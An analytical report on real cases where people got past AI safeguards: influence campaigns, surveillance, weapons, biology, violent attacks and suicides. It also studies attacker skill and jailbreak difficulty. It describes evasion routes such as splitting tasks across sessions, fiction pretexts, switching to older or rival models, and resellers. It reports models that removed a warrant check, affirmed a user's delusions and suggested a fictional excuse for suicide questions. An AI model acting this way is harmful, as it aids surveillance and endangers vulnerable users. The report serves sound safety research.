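The success of such campaigns may depend more on who posts the AI-written text than on the text itself. In one of OpenAI's cases, a user connected to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven posts with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers, so audience size probably mattered more than the writing.

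A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had reportedly set up and funded. The operator told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories and to avoid sounding like AI. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic linked the operator to a branch of Wagner that specialises in influence, and believes Russia's foreign intelligence service now controls that branch.

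Claude objected at least twice. The operator was scoring the station's journalists partly on their politics and asking which to dismiss. When Claude pointed this out, the operator gave the political criteria neutral names and kept the scores. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, which the operator wanted so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Anthropic doesn't say whether the new versions still identified anyone, so it is unclear whether the refusal protected these people or only changed the wording of the accusation.

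An operator who sold election manipulation in Malaysia responded in much the same way. After Claude identified one document as political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the same system. Changing a label or softening a phrase may count as a jailbreak under a broad definition, but it requires no special knowledge.

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. The plan included hostile comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to advise on it and, as far as OpenAI could see, the user stopped asking.

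At the end of the month, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. It had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found it in small numbers on several sites, on posts that its own models didn't seem to have written. The campaign got little attention. No YouTube video that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon had 108, though social media companies had probably removed some of the posts by then.

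The refusal did little to hinder this user. According to the status reports, the user's province alone had 300 people doing such work, and teams there had experimented with models from DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm either claim. An organisation of that size can write its own plan or use a model that no American company monitors. ChatGPT's editing of the status reports may have been more useful than its refusal, because OpenAI learned from them about the campaign and many others that had targeted Chinese dissidents.

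Some propagandists use people for work they might have given to AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. The operatives used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents, but much of the centre's published research came from local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

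### Surveillance

One of the few published figures on how often a model refused a real attacker comes from the case of an Iranian operator whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-30006. The operator used free accounts registered to 16 one-person organisations to build spyware for use against people inside Iran. Some of the web pages meant to deliver it were disguised as tools for getting round censorship, and others as a Farsi news service. The spyware recorded what people typed in the messaging app Telegram, took screenshots and collected saved passwords.

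Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious. The safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the project into small web development tasks and spread them over later, shorter sessions. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for these tasks or the total number of requests, but enough must have succeeded, because the operator ended up with spyware, a system for delivering it and a set of fake login pages. Anthropic says the operator used Claude to build and test these tools rather than to attack people with them, and doesn't report any victims.

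Two other Iranian groups worked for security agencies that keep files on citizens, and one group claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. Claude similarly refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but often helped with the software. One result was a browser extension that was disguised as a guide to prayer times and collected the identities of social media users.

This gap makes sense, because a model can only assess the information it's given. The user's purpose is clear in a request to profile a dissident but not in a request to fix a database, since most of the code in a surveillance system resembles the code in a customer database.

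But some plainly harmful requests succeeded too. A user who was apparently a Chinese police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic doesn't say what the new prompts were. In a related case, a local security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad over many sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases.

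One consultant in Mali apparently built the largest surveillance system in the report. The consultant used Claude to design a platform that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards, on all three of the country's mobile networks, for the state intelligence service. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a step that required a warrant before the system would write a file on a phone number. Anthropic doesn't report any refusals. It banned the account, but the ban doesn't affect the finished platform, which runs on local machines with local models.

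### Conventional weapons

The people in Anthropic's weapons cases already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. They used Claude mainly to write software they would otherwise have needed engineers for.

GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Its members used Claude Code to write and test software that steers and stabilises a weapon in flight. They ran several copies of Claude at once, using one to write code, another to do research and a third to check the code.

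Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The members hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. Many of the hackers used the same two methods. Survey drones and rockets need similar steering software, so a member could have made a believable request by leaving out the word "rocket".

The group fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed. Within hours, its members went back to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that they had produced a usable weapon, and the long-range missiles may have been little more than an ambition. However, the group had already built a set of simulation tools that work offline, so it can continue without Claude. Anthropic doesn't say which requests it blocked, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards delayed the rocket.

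A team of Russian freelancers, GTG-27005, wanted to build a swarm of exploding drones that could choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They trained the targeting software on footage of the war in Ukraine and used a point in the Donetsk region for demonstrations. They tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that any drone flew. They had ties to a Russian university and claimed government funding, which Anthropic couldn't verify.

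Anthropic doesn't mention any blocked requests in this case. The only barrier it says the team got past was the regional rule, which members avoided by connecting through rented servers. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, but eight were used only for ordinary freelance work, so a provider that checked one at random would probably have found nothing wrong.

One Chinese user did use a pretext, claiming to represent an American defence manufacturer while preparing a proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon, apparently for the Chinese navy. The claim is a strange choice because Anthropic's usage policy prohibits weapons development, but it may have made the subject seem less suspicious. Claude helped write more than 200 pages, then played a hostile reviewer so that the user could improve them. Again, Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude refused anything.

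In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look for suppliers and write requests for quotations. The goods were probably for Russian government and defence customers, and the manager was trying to get round European export controls. Anthropic says such work is especially hard to detect because each request looks ordinary.

Anthropic has used these cases to improve its safeguards, and it recently launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how hard the same work would be now.

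### Biology

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such work may help scientists develop vaccines, but the changes could also make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic was more concerned because the application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military institute.

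Anthropic's investigators traced the request to the biologists' platform whose operator regained access within days of a ban. The platform served dozens of researchers. Its developers knew that Claude's classifiers frustrated their customers, so they routed sensitive requests to a competitor's model and later added an automatic test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers described the work as a way to deal with excessive refusals, a description their customers would probably have agreed with.

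This is the clearest known case of people switching models because of refusals, because the platform's test shows what the developers wanted. Many operations use several models for other reasons, so using a second model proves little by itself. For example, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian propaganda operation that made videos with other companies' tools, but doesn't suggest that it turned to them because of a refusal.

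Switching is easier than jailbreaking because nobody has to defeat a safeguard. It also means that how well one provider's safeguards work depends partly on other providers' safeguards. If a competitor's model is nearly as good and refuses less, the main effect of a strict classifier on Claude is that the customer goes elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't name the competitor or say how useful its answers were, so the classifier may still have hindered the researchers, but they kept working. Claude later helped edit their research documents, from which Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

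The bird flu researcher turned to Anthropic's own older Claude models and spent several weeks using them to work on how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. The plan included work on traits that could help the virus spread through the air. The work was at a very early stage, but the researcher seemed to belong to a credible institution and probably had access to virus samples.

All the conversations took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku. Switching to an older model took almost no effort, whereas getting past the classifiers would probably have taken a great deal of expert work. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design, and much less than a stronger model could have given. This is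 the company's own estimate, but it is consistent with earlier tests of the older models. The case is good evidence that the classifiers kept this person from using the stronger models. Whether that remains useful depends on how capable models without such classifiers become.

Nothing blocked the third application, a grant proposal about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, write the entire proposal in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the design of the experiments and the statistical plans. The proposal involved live viruses and was for a laboratory associated with a state.

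The classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene. Anthropic notes that knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability. The same is true of much ordinary virology, and a classifier that blocked all of it would also block vaccine research. As far as Anthropic reports, the customer only needed to get around the regional rule, and did so through the reseller.

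Anthropic describes the people in all its biology cases as working scientists and says it does "not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names because identifying them could put them in danger. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that the company was unsure of their aims. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, goes well beyond what Anthropic had established. In the article, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says nobody was announcing a plan to build a weapon and kill everybody, and calls the situation "incredibly nuanced".

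Anthropic links open malice with a lack of sophistication because competent people know that providers are watching, so they will keep to requests with a plausible medical purpose. Some researchers may not know the real purpose of their own work. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

The argument is a sensible warning against looking only for obviously malicious users. It is less useful for deciding who is dangerous, because an innocent scientist and a careful weapons developer would send the same requests. Anthropic's evidence of concealment isn't enough to tell them apart either, because people in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve have to hide their location whatever they are working on. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states,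 it found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

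## Did people who hurt themselves or others need a jailbreak?

Some people have turned to a chatbot before hurting themselves or someone else. Most of those whose chats have become public don't seem to have used a jailbreak, because the model answered them without one. In two cases the public record includes both a refusal and how the person responded to it, and both times a short claim to be writing fiction was enough to get an answer.

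### Violent attacks

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before explosives in the vehicle went off and injured seven people. Police found that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. Fortune (2025) reported that he had asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. According to a news story copied in the AI Incident Database, he also asked about explosives and where to buy guns and materials along his route. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, reported that he asked all this in about an hour.

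Police released the questions, but a later Fortune article said the answers were still unknown. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him public information and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts. None of these reports mentions a refusal or an attempt to get around one. Tom's Hardware says some of the answers were crucial to the plan, which could be true even if the information was already public. He could probably have found most of it with a search engine, though more slowly.

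Experts told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that a chatbot can't know a question is dangerous, and that its developers have to build in the limits. Any tourist might ask about fireworks, but an hour of questions about fireworks, guns and explosives is more suspicious. A safeguard would have to check those questions together to detect the pattern.

The clearest case of an attacker getting past a refusal is that of Tristan Roberts, an 18-year-old who murdered his mother, Angela Shellis, in Prestatyn, Wales, in October 2025. Beforehand, he asked a DeepSeek chatbot which of two weapons was better for a murder, and it refused to answer. He then said he was writing a book about serial killers, asked again and got a reply, according to a press report of the court case. He also set up new Discord accounts after the platform blocked him for posting about murder.

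The chatbot's answer probably added little to what Roberts could already do. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man sentenced for murdering his mother* describes weeks of planning, in which he researched methods of killing and bought possible weapons. LADbible's headline, *AI bot told teenager to kill own mother with hammer*, overstates what happened, because the article itself describes a chatbot that first refused and then answered a question about a supposed book. The account of the chats comes from the prosecution, and no jury had to examine it because Roberts pleaded guilty (Rowlands, 2026, *Rex -v- Tristan Roberts Sentencing Remarks*).

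In other cases, people didn't need to disguise their questions. Before a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, the accused gunman reportedly asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and timing. It answered, and shortly before the attack it helped him get the gun working. Gun owners ask similar questions, and a manual would cover many of them. In Seoul, police allege that a woman charged with murdering two men had asked ChatGPT whether mixing alcohol with drugs was dangerous and could kill. Someone worried about a friend might ask the same question and need the answer urgently.

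Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025, doesn't seem to have needed instructions. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him, and ChatGPT's replies apparently affirmed these fears. A federal judge has let a lawsuit over the deaths go ahead alongside a similar state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

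Months before a person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account because of posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the posts didn't show a credible or imminent plan. OpenAI later changed its rules on when to contact the police. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026) describes another user, who received eight years' probation after OpenAI told the FBI about his conversations concerning his former girlfriend. Both cases depended on how OpenAI responded after it noticed the user, rather than on whether the model would refuse.

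### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it. They allege that it gave him detailed information about suicide methods, discouraged him from opening up to his mother and offered to help him write a note.

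The parents argue that OpenAI had already weakened the safeguards itself. They say that in 2022 ChatGPT was set to refuse when a user asked about self-harm. In May 2024, according to the complaint, OpenAI replaced this rule with instructions to let users feel heard, never leave the conversation, and not encourage self-harm. In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of forbidden content and told the model to take extra care instead.

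The dispute over jailbreaking is largely about an exchange in March 2025. Adam had asked about a method, and ChatGPT offered to help if the question was for a piece of writing, and said it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. He then asked something more specific. ChatGPT did not answer at first and gave him crisis resources. When he said he was building a character, it answered. His parents say ChatGPT had taught him how to get round its safeguards.

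They also say OpenAI had plenty of warning, because its systems had flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16.

In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the company claimed ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it. In the filing, as quoted by Futurism, OpenAI blames his "misuse" of the product, among other things. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says he broke several rules, including one against bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told PC Gamer that the response was "disturbing" and that OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else.

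Both sides could be right about the 100 referrals. The complaint itself describes ChatGPT suggesting help and then continuing to discuss the subject, so the number of referrals doesn't show that the safeguards worked.

OpenAI's argument about circumvention is weaker, at least on the published evidence. Adam's claim that he was building a character can explain the answer that followed it, but in other exchanges the family quotes, he said plainly that he was suicidal and ChatGPT still discussed methods with him. In the last conversation, it told him it knew what he was asking. If those quotations are fair, he didn't need to get around any safeguard in those exchanges. However, OpenAI says the family quoted selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check how often he used a pretext. The company has also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken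 over a long conversation, which can happen without any attempt to evade them.

No court has yet decided who is right. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated so that one judge can handle the evidence and legal questions they share. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by December. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to stricter liability, or a service, as the company maintains.

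The newest family to join alleges a failure that involved no pretext. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father says that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.

### When a story is not a disguise

Roberts and Adam Raine both told a chatbot that their questions were for a story, but their cases were different. Roberts wanted to hurt someone else, and when the chatbot refused to help, he lied to get around the refusal. He fits the usual idea of an attacker, although he was unskilled.

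Adam was the person the safeguard was supposed to protect. By his family's account, ChatGPT suggested the fictional reason before he used it, and he was open about his real state of mind both before and after using it. According to the complaint, he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, whereas an attacker hides his purpose because discovery would ruin the plan.

A person in distress who says a question is for a character may also be telling part of the truth. Some people write stories about painful things because it is easier than talking about themselves, and someone undecided about suicide might partly mean it when he gives this reason. A novelist could honestly give the same reason. It is often possible to distinguish these people by reading the earlier conversation, but not from their words alone.

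The two situations therefore call for different safeguards. A provider can respond to an attacker by making the pretext harder to use and banning the account. If a user has already described a suicide attempt, the model should give little weight to a sudden claim that the question is about a character, and it certainly shouldn't suggest that excuse. Banning this user might cut off referrals to help as well as harmful answers.

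In OpenAI's defense, a chatbot can't see who is typing, and ending every conversation about suicide would turn away novelists, worried parents, and people who only want to talk. But a model can refuse to give suicide methods and still keep talking to the person.

A user may also want fiction for its own sake. Massachusetts prosecutors charged a teenager in August 2026 with murdering members of his family and allege that he had used ChatGPT to create dark fantasies, according to another IBTimes UK article (2026). Nobody has shown that he used the stories to get past a refusal.

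### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. They mainly accuse the company of calling ChatGPT safe when it wasn't (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting with violence and suicide or failing to discourage them. Florida had made similar claims in June.

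The complaints say that some safeguards are easy to evade, but most of the failures they allege involve no evasion. According to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions and helped some of them plan attacks. A safeguard that looks for forbidden requests would miss much of this. For example, a man who says his mother is poisoning him hasn't asked for anything forbidden, and the harm comes from the model agreeing with him.

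These are allegations, and the eight suits are not eight separate investigations, because the states share lawyers and large passages of the complaints are identical. The states are suing largely under consumer protection law, so they have good reason to stress what an ordinary customer would encounter and little reason to discuss users who set out to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

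### Sorting the cases

The table sorts ten cases by what the public record shows about refusals. Roberts's lie was deliberate, so it counts as a jailbreak in the broad sense, but the table's "deliberate jailbreak" category includes only people who copied or worked out a method of defeating the safeguards.

| Group | Case | How the chats came to light |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal reported | Las Vegas explosion | Police examined his devices |
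| No refusal reported | Florida State University shooting | Investigation after the attack |
| No refusal reported | Seoul deaths | Police investigation |
| No refusal reported | Soelberg | Investigation after the deaths |
| No refusal reported | Mathias Habib | Investigation after his death, then a lawsuit |
| Refusal easily passed | Tristan Roberts | Police investigation and prosecution |
| Refusal easily passed, in at least one exchange | Adam Raine | His parents searched his devices |
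| Deliberate jailbreak | None | |
| Too little information | Tumbler Ridge shooting | OpenAI had already banned the account |
| Too little information | Massachusetts killings | Prosecutors |
| Too little information | Former Goldman Sachs analyst | OpenAI told the FBI |

Ten cases are far too few for percentages. Police and court records can leave refusals out, so a case with no reported refusal may still have involved one. Even the 33 coordinated suits would be a small and unusual sample, because each was filed only after a family or a surviving user found a lawyer.

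Nearly all of these cases became public only after somebody died and others looked through the chats. The Raines say that OpenAI's part in their son's death would have stayed hidden if they hadn't searched his devices. A person who gave up after a refusal and hurt nobody would leave no police file or lawsuit, so these cases can't show how often refusals work. A careful killer who used an elaborate jailbreak and deleted the chats might also be missing, but there is no sign of one in the known cases.

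## How skilled are the people who get past safeguards?

Using a model to do serious harm can take three separate skills. One is getting past the safeguards. Another is knowing the field, such as hacking or virology, well enough to ask for the right things and notice when an answer is wrong. The third is building software, called scaffolding, that lets the model carry out long tasks by itself. Scaffolding assigns the work, runs the model's commands and collects the results.

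People often have one of these skills without the others. The early hobbyists who got ChatGPT to explain how to cook methamphetamine didn't need to know whether the recipe worked. The bird flu researcher knew the field, but avoided Anthropic's strictest classifiers just by using an older model. GTG-1002, the espionage group, built elaborate scaffolding but told Claude a simple lie about working for a security firm. Tristan Roberts apparently had none of the three skills, but got an answer when he asked a chatbot about murder weapons.

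A provider that calls an attacker "sophisticated" could mean any of these.

### The 832 banned accounts

The most detailed figures on hackers' skill come from Anthropic staff. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The team kept only those with enough detail to analyse, so the sample isn't random and probably leaves out people who asked for one piece of malware and left.

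The team summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 matches to 482 techniques. Two-thirds of the users (560) used Claude to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or moving from one computer to another inside a network they had already broken into.

The researchers then gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points depended on how clearly the user meant harm, how technically skilled they were, how they avoided detection, and other intelligence about them. Up to 35 more depended on how much the model could contribute, with the most points for API access and for tools such as Claude Code, which can automate an attack. The last 30 were for actual or possible harm.

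Security analysts traditionally multiply such parts, so the score is zero if any part is zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, to avoid overlooking a beginner who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack or a criminal whose finished malware has no known victims. Adding is sensible for deciding whom to investigate first, but it means an account can score fairly high without anyone having come to harm. The researchers also say the scores don't predict whether an attack would succeed.

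The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily. They also report that more low- and medium-skill users were asking for help inside live networks, whereas previously they had mostly asked for help with preparation.

The users' behaviour changed less than their risk scores did. The median user tried 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. If many users had scores just below the medium-risk threshold, a small general increase would have moved many of them above it. Newer models may also have raised the scores, which depend partly on what the model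 can do. The researchers accept that better detection may have contributed too.

### What a correlation of 0.28 can show

Skill was a poor predictor of risk. Claude graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, considering how much expertise the work required and whether the tools were custom-made. Guru and colleagues removed this grade from the risk score and compared it with the remainder. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring this shows that differences in skill accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

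This is good evidence that, among the people Anthropic caught, what unskilled users did often worried the company about as much as what skilled users did. It is weaker evidence about hackers in general, because the sample includes only people Anthropic noticed. Suppose Anthropic notices users who either write advanced attack code or ask for something blatantly destructive. Nearly all the unskilled users it catches will then have asked for something destructive, while the skilled ones may have done either. Skill and danger could therefore look almost unrelated among the banned users even if more skilled hackers are generally more dangerous.

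Random errors in the grades would also weaken the correlation. How much depends on each measure's reliability, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the skill grade and the remaining risk score were each 60% reliable, for example, the observed correlation of 0.28 would imply a true one of about 0.47 (0.28 divided by 0.6). The real reliabilities are unknown because the study doesn't compare Claude's grades with those of human experts.

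Skill grades are harder to trust for people who used agents, including the 80% of users in the study who misused Claude Code. An agent chooses many of its own commands, so a beginner's session can contain expert-looking work that Claude did. An expert who types short, lazy instructions may also look like a beginner.

The researchers also found that leaving out the skill grade hardly changed the ranking of the accounts. The top six stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.96. The close match is unsurprising, because the skill grade is only one of several parts of the 35 points for the user, so most of the score was the same in both versions.

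Anthropic also treats the risk score as a measure of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. But measuring uplift requires an estimate of what the person could have done alone. A skilled hacker might score higher for work she could have done herself in a week than a novice does for something he could never have done alone, so the correlation can't show who gains most from the model.

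The study grades hacking skill, not skill at getting past safeguards. It doesn't report how many of the 832 had a request refused or how they responded.

Guru and colleagues argue that scaffolding now distinguishes the most dangerous users. Their main example is GTG-1002, which scored the full 100 points but used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk users. The argument is plausible but relies heavily on this one case. They also found that the 54 users who attempted lateral movement averaged 56 points, compared with 47 for all users. Some of that gap may come from the scoring itself, since the researchers treat techniques like this as especially risky.

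Building scaffolding may not stay a rare skill for long, because writing software is one of the things models do best. A chatbot may have written part of exploit_agent, the automated break-in system.

### When almost anyone could do it

Two studies from 2024 suggest that getting past safeguards once took very little skill. Their findings are now historical, because the models and safeguards they describe are more than two years old.

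Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people with varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks by hand. They often succeeded, whether or not they knew much about language models. This fits what hobbyists were doing at the time and suggests that ordinary skill with words mattered more than technical training. The researchers then built a system in which an AI model helped to write the jailbreaks, which further reduced the skill people needed.

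*Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind review of nearly 200 media reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. The review included fake images, audio and video as well as text. Most cases involved tools that anyone could use, often without advanced technical skill. Jailbreaks and other attacks on the models themselves were much rarer. The most common tactic was impersonation. In one case, a company reportedly lost HK$200 million (about $26 million) after an employee joined a video meeting in which everyone else was a computer-generated fake.

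Marchal and Xu warn that journalists may prefer sensational cases. News reports are also poor for counting jailbreaks, because a journalist who sees a faked video usually can't tell whether its maker had to get past a refusal. The review is better evidence that people could do a lot of harm without technical skill than that they rarely used jailbreaks.

### How strong safeguards raised the requirement

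The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has experts try to break AI models' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For the older one, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons, and could use a weakness that was already public. For the newer one, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

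UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so safeguards have made jailbreaking harder but not impossible. The difficulty varies widely. Jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than those that providers run themselves. UK AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

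By 2026, AI models had become better defended against hacking requests. That spring, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to answer malicious hacking requests, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

The next model, GPT-5.6, went through several rounds of testing and repair. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and that the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model as capable as before. But the testers could read the exact policy, see the reasoning of the model that checked for misuse and learn immediately which classifiers they had set off. Criminals don't get that help, so the testers' times are closer to a minimum for experts than to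 an estimate of how long an outsider would need.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems considerably harder to jailbreak. Four private organisations that specialise in jailbreaks tested it and, according to OpenAI, found none that made the model give forbidden help and left it able to do the work. On a fixed set of jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol safely handled 10% of severe biological requests and 59% of hacking requests, while Astra safely handled 98% and 92%.

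These are OpenAI's own figures, and a fixed test can't measure how a model would perform against someone who learns from each failure. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attack code, and the company then took steps to block them. Still, the improvement is large, and four experienced teams failed to produce a qualifying result.

The cost of breaking the weakest models is just as important, because attackers can choose which model to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

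FAR.AI couldn't break GPT-5.6 Sol in July, although UK AISI had repeatedly broken it within hours. UK AISI's inside view of the safeguards probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI had also worked to block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. Together, the results suggest that a top expert with inside help can still break a model's safeguards in an afternoon, which a capable outsider may not manage at a moderate cost.

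### What bounty hunters achieved

Providers also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards, and the results give some idea of how rare the necessary skill is. In its first bounty programme for classifiers, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that got detailed answers to all of them. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and none found one.

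Defenders did less well in a public challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, an average of nearly 900 each. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another came close to doing so, and the other two needed several methods.

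Both contests used old models and early classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on newer classifiers, in which nobody got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. US government testers have also examined Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic says the testers agree that these safeguards are "extraordinarily strong".

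The participants chose to enter and presumably thought they had a chance, so most of the public would do worse. But many attackers don't need a universal jailbreak. Someone who wants a single answer can stop after getting it, and a participant who failed to pass all eight levels may still have passed five.

For long hacking tasks, however, a universal jailbreak is much more valuable. OpenAI points out that real help with hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange has to put in more and more effort, and the model's work gets worse. OpenAI makes a similar argument about biology, where it expects a novice to need repeated help when things go wrong. In both fields, the person would also have to avoid being banned throughout.

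All these hours measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak. While a jailbreak still works, using one that someone else found may take no more skill than pasting it into a chat window.

### The skill a model can supply

Safeguards have become harder to get past, but over the same years models have become better at replacing a user's own knowledge. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible plan than those who had only the internet (the plausible range was 2.8 to 7.9 times). A feasible plan is far from a finished experiment, but the institute's internal studies also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

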